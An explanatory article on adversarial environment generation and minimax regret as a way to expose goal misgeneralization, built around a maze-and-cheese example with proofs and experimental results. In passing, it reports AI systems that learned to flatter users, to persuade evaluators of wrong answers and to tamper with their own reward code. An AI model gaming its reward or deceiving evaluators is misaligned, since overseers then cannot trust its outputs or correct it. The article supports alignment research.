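# Adversarial environment generation to find where proxy signals and intended outcomes come apart

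## When a proxy and the intended outcome agree in training

Adversarial environment generation is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. One process, the learner, practises a task. Another, the adversary, picks or builds the situations the learner practises in, favouring those with a high score on some measure, usually of how far the learner falls short. Researchers first promoted the approach as a way to train agents on less experience and to make them competent in unfamiliar surroundings. It is also relevant to a narrower problem, in which an agent can learn a goal that happened to match its designers' goal during training, and then pursue it competently in situations where the two goals differ.

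*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulated mouse in a maze. The mouse earns a reward when it reaches the cheese, which is in the top-left corner in nearly all its training mazes. "Go to the cheese" is the true goal, meaning the outcome the designer intends, written as a reward function. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that rewards nearly the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. When the cheese is in the corner, a cheese-seeking mouse and a corner-seeking mouse take equally short routes and earn the same reward. When the cheese is somewhere else, the corner-seeking mouse still steers skilfully around the walls, but it goes to the corner instead of the cheese.

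### Return and regret

A level is one fully specified environment. For the mouse, that means one layout of walls, one starting square and one square for the cheese. The level space, written $\Theta$, is the set of all levels the adversary can produce, and $\theta$ is a single level in it.

The learner's behaviour is its policy, $\pi$: a rule that takes the level and the current state and gives a probability to each available action (here up, left, down and right). A reward function $R$ attaches a number to each step. The mouse gets +1 for the step that lands on the cheese and 0 for every other step. The return is the total reward over an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

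$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\cdots\right]$$

where $r_k$ is the number that $R$ attaches to step $k$, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over any chance in the policy or the environment. A mouse that reaches the cheese on step $d$ therefore earns $\gamma^{d-1}$, so a shorter route pays more.

Regret is the best return achievable in a level minus the return the learner gets there:

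$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Suppose the mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a room five squares by five with no inner walls, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If the cheese is in the top-left corner, four steps away, the best return is $0.9^3 = 0.729$. A mouse that goes to the top-left corner and stays there gets this return, so its regret is zero. If the cheese is in the bottom-right corner, also four steps from the start, the best return is still 0.729, but the same mouse gets nothing, so its regret is 0.729. If a wall seals off the cheese, every policy gets a return of zero, so the mouse's regret is zero again.

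### Two places where a proxy can sit

In the mouse's case, the reward is correct, since it is given for getting the cheese and for nothing else, but the mouse has learned to pursue a proxy. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a learner trained with a correct reward stays capable in new situations but pursues a proxy goal there.

The reward can also be a proxy. Suppose the designer had noticed that the cheese was always in the corner and rewarded the mouse for going there. This would be reward misspecification, where the reward used in training differs from the intended outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

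*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) separates the two failures using three objectives: the ideal objective the designers have in mind, the design objective they write down, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system ends up doing. Misspecification is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and the behaviour it produces is commonly called "specification gaming". Goal misgeneralization is a gap between the design and revealed objectives. A footnote in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a fairly practical way to tell which has occurred. An agent exploiting a bad reward scores highly on that reward while behaving in an unintended way, whereas a misgeneralizing agent scores poorly on the reward it was trained on.

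The standard method computes regret from the training reward, so what an adversary can find depends on which goal that reward tracks. If the reward is for reaching the cheese, a corner-seeking mouse has regret in levels where the cheese is away from the corner. The adversary can select those levels, and training on them pushes the mouse towards the cheese. If the reward is for reaching the corner, the same mouse has zero regret in every level, so the adversary finds nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is reliable in levels where the two goals differ, but acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly those cases.

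So the standard method addresses goal misgeneralization directly, but it can address reward misspecification only with some information about the true goal beyond the flawed reward. The flawed reward may not separate good behaviour from bad at all. In the simulated cleaning task of *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), for example, a policy that hides dirt scores as well as one that bins it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) supplies the extra information as an assumption about how strongly the proxy reward correlates with the true one. It then trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst reward that fits the assumption.

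Real systems can show both failures together. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes an experiment in which researchers trained AI systems in environments that allowed minor gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear. The flawed reward taught the systems to do this, and the behavior occasionally generalized to tampering with their own code to change their reward function.

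### Distinguishing levels

Moving the cheese exposed the proxy, and leaving it in the corner did not. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make that difference exact. Write $R$ for the true goal and $\tilde R$ for the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

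The room with cheese in the top-left corner satisfies this condition, because every shortest path to the corner is also a shortest path to the cheese. Training in this room therefore never penalises an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly. The condition doesn't require the reverse, that every optimal way of pursuing the intended outcome is also optimal for the proxy, because that has no bearing on whether perfect pursuit of the proxy is penalised.

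For a constant $C \geq 0$, a level $\theta$ is $C$-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best true return. In symbols, some $\pi$ in $\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)$ has $G^R(\pi;\theta) > C$.

The definition requires only that at least one proxy-optimal policy have regret above $C$, and other proxy-optimal policies may do better. In the maze, the proxy goal gives a reward of +1 only the first time the mouse steps into the corner. In the five-by-five room with the cheese at bottom right, a mouse that goes to the top-left corner and stays there is optimal for the proxy and has a regret of 0.729. A mouse that goes to the corner and then crosses the room to the cheese is also optimal for the proxy. It reaches the cheese on step 12, so its return is $0.9^{11}$, or about 0.314, and its regret is about 0.415. The room is still $C$-distinguishing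 for every $C$ below 0.729 because of the first mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the full name "possibly proxy $C$-distinguishing" because a given corner-seeking learner may do better than the worst one.

Some mazes land in less obvious places:

- If the cheese is away from the corner but walled off from the mouse, the level is non-distinguishing. Every policy earns zero true return, so every policy is optimal, including all the corner-seeking ones.
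- If the mouse can reach the cheese but the corner is walled off, the level is distinguishing. No policy can earn the proxy reward, so all policies tie under the proxy goal, and some of them avoid the cheese.
- If the only route to the cheese winds through 50 steps of a larger maze, the best return at $\gamma = 0.9$ is below 0.006. A mouse that ignores the cheese loses something, so the level isn't non-distinguishing, but it can't lose as much as 0.1. For $C = 0.1$ the level belongs to neither class.

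With $C = 0$, every level falls into one class or the other. A larger $C$ picks out only the levels where following the proxy leads to a meaningfully worse outcome.

A proxy-distinguishing distribution shift is a change from a training distribution to a deployment distribution that puts more probability on $C$-distinguishing levels. The total probability of these levels is $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ in deployment, with $\beta > \alpha$, and the remaining probability is on non-distinguishing levels. The worrying case is when $\alpha$ is close to zero and $\beta$ is close to one.

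Suppose one training room in a thousand has the cheese at bottom right and the others have it at top left, so $\alpha = 0.001$. A perfect cheese-seeker averages 0.729. A mouse that always goes to the top left corner and stays there averages $0.999 \times 0.729$, or about 0.728. Because this gap is only a tenth of a percent, a training process that stops slightly short of perfection could easily have settled on either mouse. If the cheese is always at bottom right in deployment, so $\beta = 1$, the cheese-seeker still averages 0.729 but the corner-seeker gets nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

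### Demonstrations in trained agents

Langosco and colleagues gave the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning, in a paper first circulated in 2021 and published at ICML in 2022. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

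The agent's behaviour fit both "go right" and "go to the end wall". Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it in all 114 episodes where it got that far. Yet the critic, the part of the agent's network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. One training run had produced two different proxies in the same agent, and neither was getting the coin.

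Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and also tested the agent with the coin made invisible. Its rewards barely changed, which suggests that it collected coins only by accident on its way to the end. They also found the failure in settings very different from a platform game. In one, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow an expert partner. At test time it was paired with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert and accumulated penalties, although it could observe its own past rewards. In another, a large language model saw ten examples of working out sums with two unknowns by asking the user for the missing values. It then asked "What's 6?" when given 6 + 2, a sum with no unknowns.

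These experiments show that the failure can happen. They give much less evidence of how often it does, and Shah and colleagues note that many of their examples were deliberately constructed.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue the coin, and more randomization helped further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say this 2% prevented the failure. Shah and colleagues got a similar effect by varying the coin's position within only the rightmost fifth of each level, and the trained agent could then handle coins placed anywhere.

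Adding a little variety to the training levels isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse on mazes with the cheese in the top-right corner, then let the cheese vary within a region around that corner. The mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues sampled levels from a fixed distribution in their own grid-worlds, they needed closer to 10% of them to be distinguishing levels in two cases out of three.

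### Why rare distinguishing levels call for a search

If $\alpha$ is exactly zero, the reward does not favor the true goal over the proxy. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows in a lemma that if two goals have the same optimal policies in every training environment but diverge substantially outside them, a training process that can return any capable agent optimal in training may return one that pursues the wrong goal. Which goal the agent pursues then depends on the learner's inductive biases, its built-in tendency to learn some patterns before others.

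Those biases are hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favouring colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger study of the same kind, with over 100 training pipelines and over 250 new maze environments, and found that agents usually favoured shape over colour. They also found that goals from an early stage of training persisted after a later stage had rewarded something else, so a designer who looks only at the final training task could miss the proxy. Brown and Young can predict many of these preferences from the training history, though so far only in small mazes with a dozen training objects.

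Designers can add the missing variety by hand, which works well when they know what to vary, but that is hard to know. CoinRun generated a new layout for every level, with different obstacles and enemies, but did not vary the position of the coin. Shah and colleagues regard anticipating all the relevant kinds of diversity as the core difficulty, because countless features stay constant in any training set without anyone deciding that they should. Their example is a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, which learns to book restaurants when it should have learned to ask where its user wants to meet.

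Sampling levels at random from a broad space avoids having to guess which ones distinguish the proxy from the intended outcome, but it finds them slowly when they are rare. If one level in 100,000 distinguishes the two, the correction the learner gets from it competes, on average, with training on 99,999 levels where the proxy works perfectly well. Collecting more levels from the same distribution doesn't change that ratio.

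A search can change the ratio if it uses a criterion that doesn't require knowing the proxy. Regret is a candidate because its definition uses only the true reward, the best achievable return and the learner's own return. In the five-by-five room, the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 with the cheese at top left and 0.729 with the cheese at bottom right. An adversary that selects for higher regret will choose the second room, even without any information about corners.

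## Choosing the score the adversary maximises

Three mazes are enough to distinguish the main scores an adversary could maximise. Suppose a mouse gets a return of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for missing it, with no discounting. In the corner maze, the cheese is in the top-left corner. In the moved-cheese maze, it is somewhere else within reach. In the sealed maze, it is also somewhere else, but walls cut it off from the mouse. A mouse that always heads for the top-left corner gets returns of 1, 0 and 0, while the best possible returns are 1, 1 and 0. It falls short only in the moved-cheese maze, so that is the only one of the three where training can correct its goal.

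| | Corner maze | Moved-cheese maze | Sealed maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner-seeking mouse's return | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best possible return | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score: random choice | same for all | same for all | same for all |
| Score: minus the return | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score: regret | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score: learnability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random selection doesn't depend on the mouse's performance, so the moved-cheese maze appears only by chance. An adversary that minimises return will avoid the corner maze but won't favour the moved-cheese maze over the sealed one, because the mouse gets nothing in either. An adversary that maximises regret will choose the moved-cheese maze. Learnability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of attempts on which the learner succeeds. It is zero in all three mazes, because this mouse either always succeeds or always fails in each one.

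### Rules for choosing under ignorance

Three of these scores correspond to rules from decision theory for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) traces the connection using John Milnor's classification of such rules. Training on random levels matches Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats every possibility as equally likely. Minimising return matches Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which picks the option with the best worst outcome. Maximising regret matches Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, which picks the option with the smallest maximum regret.

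*Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026), a paper on decisions that rest on unreliable predictions, also credits Savage's 1951 formulation. It describes regret as the more optimistic criterion because regret gives weight to performance in good scenarios as well as bad ones. In a maze, scoring 0.7 when 1 was possible counts as much as scoring 0 when 0.3 was possible. A disaster that no policy could have avoided adds no regret. This keeps the adversary away from sealed mazes, but it also means that a small maximum regret doesn't guarantee a good outcome in every level.

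Dennis and colleagues introduced the term "unsupervised environment design" for methods that turn an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls, into a training distribution suited to the current learner. They also proved that minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds in every level where success is possible, under two conditions. Such a policy must exist, and every outcome must be either a success or a failure, with the gap in reward between the worst success and the best failure larger than the spread of rewards within either class. A policy that succeeds in every solvable level then has regret smaller than the gap, whereas a policy that fails in even one has regret at least as large as the gap.

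The other two rules, averaging and maximin, lack this property. Suppose there are five levels, a cautious policy that scores 75 in all of them, and five bolder policies that each score 100 in four levels and 0 in a different fifth one. Averaging selects a bold policy, because its mean score is 80, even though its largest regret is 100 and the cautious policy's is only 25. For maximin, suppose there are two levels, and no policy can do well in one of them. Policy A scores 0 in both, while policy B scores −1 in that level and 100 in the other. Maximin selects A because its worst score is higher, although B scores only one point lower in the first level and 100 points higher in the second.

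### Why a high average return permits the proxy

Ordinary training tries to maximise average return on a fixed distribution of levels, but in practice it falls slightly short. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this with a slack $\varepsilon$, so that training may produce any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. Their Theorem 1 concerns the distribution shift described earlier, in which $C$-distinguishing levels have probability $\alpha$ in training and $\beta$ in deployment. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and $\alpha\leq\varepsilon$, then training may produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and loses more than $\beta C$ in deployment.

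The proof builds such a policy and then checks how it does.

1. In each $C$-distinguishing level, let the policy copy a proxy-optimal policy that falls more than $C$ short of the best true return. One must exist, by the definition of a $C$-distinguishing level. In every other level, let it copy any proxy-optimal policy.
2. In training, the policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels, because there every proxy-optimal policy is also optimal for the true goal. On distinguishing levels it can lose at most 1, and these have probability $\alpha$. Its average loss is therefore at most $\alpha$, which is within the slack.
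3. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ on each distinguishing level, and these have probability $\beta$. Its average loss is therefore more than $\beta C$.

Suppose the best return is 1 in every level, a corner-seeking mouse gets 0 in the distinguishing levels, $\alpha$ is 0.01, $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 and $\beta$ is 0.9. The mouse averages 0.99 in training, which is within the permitted range of 0.98 to 1, but 0.10 in deployment.

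The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, not that it is likely, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave the learner's inductive biases out of the model. Tighter optimisation reduces the problem only gradually. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.005, the full corner-seeker no longer qualifies, but a mouse that ignores the cheese in half of the distinguishing levels, weighted by how often they occur, loses exactly 0.005 and still qualifies.

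### Why a small maximum regret rules it out

Theorem 2 replaces the average with the worst case. A policy $\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret if its largest regret is at most $\varepsilon$ above the smallest that any policy can manage:

$$\max_{\theta\in\Theta}G^R(\pi;\theta)\;\leq\;\min_{\pi'}\max_{\theta\in\Theta}G^R(\pi';\theta)+\varepsilon$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the adversary choose a distribution over levels, but the maximum comes out the same, since an average can't exceed its largest member. They prove that every such policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return under any deployment distribution inside the level space. The argument takes four steps:

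1. The learner can see which level it is in, so a single policy can play optimally in every level. That policy has zero regret everywhere, which makes the minimum on the right-hand side zero.
2. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level.
3. Its average regret is then at most $\varepsilon$ under any distribution over those levels, including the deployment distribution.
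4. Since one policy can be best in every level at once, average regret is exactly the shortfall from the best average return. The policy is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of optimal in deployment.

In the numerical example, the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in any moved-cheese maze, which exceeds the slack of 0.02, so it fails the condition. Any mouse that meets the condition averages at least 0.98 in deployment, whatever the values of $\beta$ and the training frequency $\alpha$. The proof assumes nothing about the proxy, so it covers every proxy, including ones nobody has thought of.

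The theorem limits how much reward an agent can lose by pursuing a proxy. A mouse could still head for the corner wherever this loses no more than $\varepsilon$, as in the earlier 50-step maze. The guarantee also covers only the levels the generator can produce. If the generator can't move the cheese out of the corner, a mouse that always heads for the corner has zero regret in all of those levels and counts as a perfect minimax regret policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that designers in this position may need a different approach, and cite work on agents that ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations. The argument also assumes that the reward is correct.

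The converse also holds (their Corollary 3). Suppose a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal under every distribution over the level space. This includes distributions that put all their weight on a single level, so the policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, which puts it within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret. The policies that withstand every shift are therefore exactly the approximate minimax regret policies. Another training method might still find one, and a designer who knows the deployment distribution in advance could accept a policy that doesn't withstand every shift.

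Real adversaries don't always find the worst level. Suppose the adversary finds levels whose regret is within $\eta$ of the true maximum, and the learner reduces the regret on those levels to $\varepsilon$. The true maximum is then at most $\varepsilon+\eta$, and so is the loss in deployment. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.02 and $\eta$ at 0.05, the learner loses at most 0.07. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this as a bound that worsens linearly with the adversary's error, so it is useful only when that error is small. If moved-cheese mazes exist in the level space and the adversary has never found one, the highest regret it can find for a corner-seeker is 0 when the true maximum is 1. Then $\eta$ is 1 and the bound is uninformative. The adversary also needs the best return in each level, which designers usually have to estimate.

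Reaching a minimax regret policy is also difficult. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) gives the usual guarantee that if the learner and the adversary reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its strategy, then under suitable conditions on the reward the learner can solve every solvable level. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, argue that training two neural networks against each other is unlikely to reach such an equilibrium. They replace the adversary's network with weights on a fixed list of levels, add a bonus for spreading the weights out, and update the weights much faster than the learner.

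Monette and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to a first-order equilibrium when the score is regret. At such a point, neither side can gain much by a small step, but the learner could still have large regret somewhere. Their proof therefore doesn't guarantee the policy that Theorem 2 assumes. In experiments, they dropped some of the proof's assumptions because these hurt performance, and the resulting method beat earlier ones in two of three environments.

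### What goes wrong when the adversary minimises return

Scoring levels by low return instead of high regret spares the designer from working out the best return in each level, and a mouse that pursues the proxy does get a low return in distinguishing levels. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues show in their Theorem 4 that low return gives no comparable protection. Let $v$ be the best return that any policy can get in the hardest level. Every policy's worst-case return is then at most $v$, so a policy that gets $v$ in that level and at least $v$ in every other level is optimal under the maximin rule. In those other levels, its return can be as low as the lowest achievable return that is still at least $v$.

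If the level space contains one sealed maze, $v$ is zero and every policy is optimal, including the corner-seeker and a mouse that never moves. Deleting the sealed mazes raises $v$ only as far as the next hardest level allows. With the earlier discount factor of 0.9, a 50-step maze keeps $v$ below 0.006. In the five-by-five room with the cheese at bottom right, the mouse that visited the top-left corner before fetching the cheese got 0.314 when 0.729 was available. Because 0.314 is still far above $v$, the maximin rule does not penalise this detour.

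Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested the rule. They took three adversaries that keep a level buffer, a stored set of high-scoring levels on which the learner trains repeatedly, and replaced the regret score with the negative of the learner's return. The buffers quickly filled with levels in which the learner got nothing. In the maze task, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the buffer for most training distributions, compared with about 18% of the ordinary supply of corner mazes and about 7% of the supply with the cheese placed anywhere. The share fell to around half of the buffer when the underlying distribution consisted entirely of distinguishing levels.

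The trained mice did badly even when the cheese was in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the mice rarely received a reward and so had little to learn from. This makes the experiment good evidence against minimising return as a training method, but weaker evidence about goal misgeneralization, because an agent must be competent before it can misgeneralize its goal.

The same problem appears in the control of physical systems. In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a driving agent whose adversary chooses both the weather and the starting speed. A bad enough snowstorm at a high enough speed makes a crash certain, and a policy trained only on such cases never learns to drive in good weather. They keep the worst-case objective but apply it only to conditions that a classifier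 judges survivable. The evidence for that classifier is uneven, because one safe run proves that a condition is survivable, while a crash may only mean that the current policy is poor. On the harder starting conditions in their simulated tasks, the method kept the system safe in over 50% more cases than the best existing method.

Removing unsolvable levels makes minimising return nearly equivalent to maximising regret. If every remaining level is solvable and success is worth 1, regret is 1 minus the return, so the two scores rank levels identically. But the designer then has to determine which levels are solvable, which is the same as finding the best possible return in each.

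### Learnability

*PACE* (2026) raises a different objection, that regret measures what a level could teach in theory and so tends to select levels beyond the learner's current ability. *PACE* instead scores levels by how much a trial update changes the learner's parameters. Scoring levels by learnability is a simpler way to address the same objection.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) takes the formula $p(1-p)$ from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues and justifies it as an expected improvement. Here $p$ is the chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from, and $1-p$ is the room left for improvement. The product is also the variance of the outcome when success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so it measures how inconsistent the learner is. It peaks at 0.25, when the learner succeeds half the time.

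By default, Rutherford and colleagues' method tests the learner on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. Half of each training batch comes from this set and half from new random levels. They compared the method with random training and with regret-based methods on two robot navigation tasks and two families of grid-worlds. To test robustness, they drew 10,000 random solvable levels for the single-robot task and looked at the small fraction on which each trained agent did worst. Agents trained with their method did better on their worst levels than the other agents did on theirs, though all the methods had similar average success rates.

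These results count against the usual estimates of regret more than against regret itself. The regret-based methods used scores that tracked the learner's success rate, $p$. When Rutherford and colleagues used a score closer to true regret, $1-p$ on solvable levels only, it matched learnability on the single-robot task. Without that restriction, the score did poorly because $1-p$ is highest on levels nobody can solve. Learnability doesn't need the restriction, since an unsolvable level has $p=0$ and scores zero. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopted learnability as a level score partly because of this comparison.

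However, the zero at $p=0$ is a weakness for finding proxies. Once a committed corner-seeker has mastered the corner mazes, it succeeds on every attempt there and on none of the moved-cheese mazes. Its learnability is then zero throughout the level space, so moving the cheese doesn't raise the adversary's score. A result like Theorem 2 therefore cannot hold for learnability alone.

If the mouse reaches the moved cheese by accident 5% of the time, that maze has a learnability of 0.0475. The adversary now prefers it to a corner maze that the mouse solves 99% of the time, which scores 0.0099. But a corner maze that the mouse solves half the time scores 0.25. Regret reverses this order, at 0.95 for the moved-cheese maze and 0.5 for the corner maze. Judging from the formula, a learnability adversary might therefore spend a long time improving the mouse's navigation in corner mazes, leaving the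 proxy intact, before it turned to the levels that expose the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list learnability among the alternatives that nobody had studied for goal misgeneralization, and say it might help to the extent that it leads to training on distinguishing levels.

Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. Monette and colleagues extend it to other deterministic tasks by using the variance of the return. They also note that learnability has a theoretical drawback, because it doesn't make the game zero-sum as regret does, and their convergence proof doesn't cover it. With regret, any return the learner gains on a level reduces the adversary's score by the same amount.

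### When the learner cannot tell levels apart

The proof of Theorem 2 assumes that the learner can see which level it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) examines what happens when it can't. One example is a T-maze, a corridor that forks at the end. The goal is on the left in one version and on the right in the other, and the learner can't see which version it is in. Reaching the goal earns 1, and choosing the wrong side earns −1.

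An agent that guesses at random has an average return of 0, and the best return in either version is 1, so its regret is 1 in both. Favouring the left lowers its regret in one version but raises it above 1 in the other. No policy can get regret below 1 in both versions, so this regret is irreducible.

In ordinary mazes, reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns nothing, so regret can't exceed 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret and can choose either kind of maze will therefore keep choosing T-mazes, from which the agent has nothing left to learn, and neglect the ordinary mazes where the agent could improve. Beukman and colleagues call this "regret stagnation".

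It also lets a policy that pursues the proxy satisfy minimax regret again. A mouse that guesses in the T-mazes and heads for the corner in all the others has regret 1 in the T-mazes and at most 0.9 elsewhere, so it satisfies minimax regret exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cover this case with a weaker theorem, in which the bound on the loss rises from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon+g$. Here $g$, the irreducible regret gap, is the smallest possible worst-case regret minus the smallest regret possible on the deployment distribution. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes that one policy can solve, $g$ is $1-0=1$. The bound is then about 1, which is useless because the most the mouse can win in those mazes is 0.9.

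Beukman and colleagues respond by playing the game in rounds. The first round finds a minimax regret policy and the levels its adversary selects, such as the T-mazes. The next round removes those levels and keeps the agent's behaviour unchanged for every history of observations and actions that could occur in them. The agent and a new adversary then play for minimax regret on the remaining levels. Further rounds repeat this until the adversaries have covered every level.

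Each round leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and can't raise the largest regret among the remaining levels. The policy may still be suboptimal on later levels, because some may share situations with earlier levels, and its behaviour in those situations is already fixed. Beukman and colleagues call the result a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy, and they call their algorithm for finding one ReMiDi.

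One of the settings used to test ReMiDi on irreducible regret was a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. The adversary decides whether the agent can see the answer, and hiding it multiplies the reward or penalty by ten. Guessing a hidden answer leaves a regret of almost 20, whereas regret can't exceed 2 when the answer is visible. An adversary based on level replay, which refills its buffer with the highest-regret levels it has found, trained the agent almost entirely on hidden answers. The agent then failed even when it could see the correct lever. The agent trained with ReMiDi did equally badly on hidden answers, as any agent must, but was perfect on visible ones.

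In simulated robotics, the adversary could choose between a walking task and a task that demands an arbitrary action the agent cannot know. After training, ReMiDi's agents walked much better than those trained with level replay, scoring 321 compared with −19 on one simulated body.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement of this kind to remedy the gap in their own bound. ReMiDi requires checking whether a given history could have arisen in earlier levels, which Beukman and colleagues could compute exactly in their test environments but which may be impractical elsewhere. In theory it may need as many rounds as there are levels, though in practice they ran only a few. As with plain minimax regret, the guarantees hold only at equilibrium. Beukman and colleagues also acknowledge that stagnation hadn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy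 could often do well on every level. Another is that rough estimates of regret don't favour levels with irreducible regret as consistently, so better estimates could make stagnation more common.

### How selecting levels distorts beliefs

An adversary can also mislead a learner about facts the learner can't observe. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) consider a self-driving car on roads that occasionally have invisible ice. If the adversary favours icy roads because they are difficult, the car may overestimate how common ice is and drive too slowly in fair weather. Its caution would be correct if real roads were icy as often as its training roads.

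In their fruit-choice task, an agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors on the way, and at the end must eat either an apple or a banana. Only one is correct in each level, and the agent gets no hint which. A correct apple gives a reward of 3 and a correct banana gives 10. The apple is correct in 70% of real levels, so always choosing it gives an average reward of $0.7\times3=2.1$, while always choosing the banana gives $0.3\times10=3$. The banana is the better choice until the apple's share passes 10/13, or about 77%. An adversary that raises the share from 70% to 80% therefore changes the best choice from the banana to the apple.

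A regret-maximising adversary has an incentive to keep changing the share of apple and banana levels, because an agent that always eats bananas has regret on apple levels, and one that switches to apples has regret on banana levels. Level replay did worse on this task than domain randomization, the standard practice of training on levels drawn from a fixed distribution.

As long as training still covers every kind of level, the distortion matters only if the agent is still uncertain about the hidden fact when it has to act. A mouse that can see the cheese doesn't need to know where cheese usually is, so oversampling mazes with moved cheese doesn't harm it. If the mouse couldn't see the cheese, and 99% of real mazes had it in the corner, trying the corner first would normally be the right policy. An adversary that kept moving the cheese would train the mouse out of its correct belief that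 the cheese is usually in the corner.

The simplest correction is to draw the hidden fact from its real distribution and let the adversary control everything else. In the fruit task, the adversary would choose the rooms, but the apple would still be correct 70% of the time. This worked well there because the hidden fact affected only the final reward. It is less suitable for icy roads, because the agent needs practice on them and would rarely get it.

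Jiang and colleagues therefore propose SAMPLR, which lets the adversary choose the ice as well but corrects what the agent learns from it. At each step, the method works out how likely ice really is, given the agent's experience so far, and draws an imaginary road from those probabilities. The agent then learns from what its action would have led to on that road. This requires knowing how common the hidden facts really are and having a simulator that can restart from any state.

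The SAMPLR experiments used simulated Formula 1 tracks where most days had little or no ice. Under those realistic conditions, SAMPLR and the simple correction scored about the same (616 and 618), ahead of domain randomization (581) and uncorrected level replay (543). With ice on 40% of the track, SAMPLR scored 195, domain randomization 95, the simple correction 75 and level replay 43. Level replay had shown its agent too little ice. Clear tracks offer higher returns, so there was more regret to find on them, and the adversary had shifted towards them.

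## Generating the environments: PAIRED, level replay and ACCEL

An adversary can only score the levels it can produce, so the designer must first decide which features of the environment to leave as free parameters. The adversary can also set these parameters during an episode. In an experiment with a simulated hopping robot, for example, Dennis and colleagues let the adversary apply extra torque to the robot's joints at every step.

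This decision fixes the level space, and no search can find a disagreement between the two goals outside that space. It also determines how much search is needed. In a maze with 169 squares, if only the walls vary, the cheese is always in the corner and the adversary has nothing to find. If the generator also places the cheese uniformly at random, the cheese is outside the corner in 168 of 169 mazes on average, and random sampling exposes the proxy almost at once. An adversary is most useful between these extremes, where levels that distinguish the two goals exist but random sampling rarely produces them.

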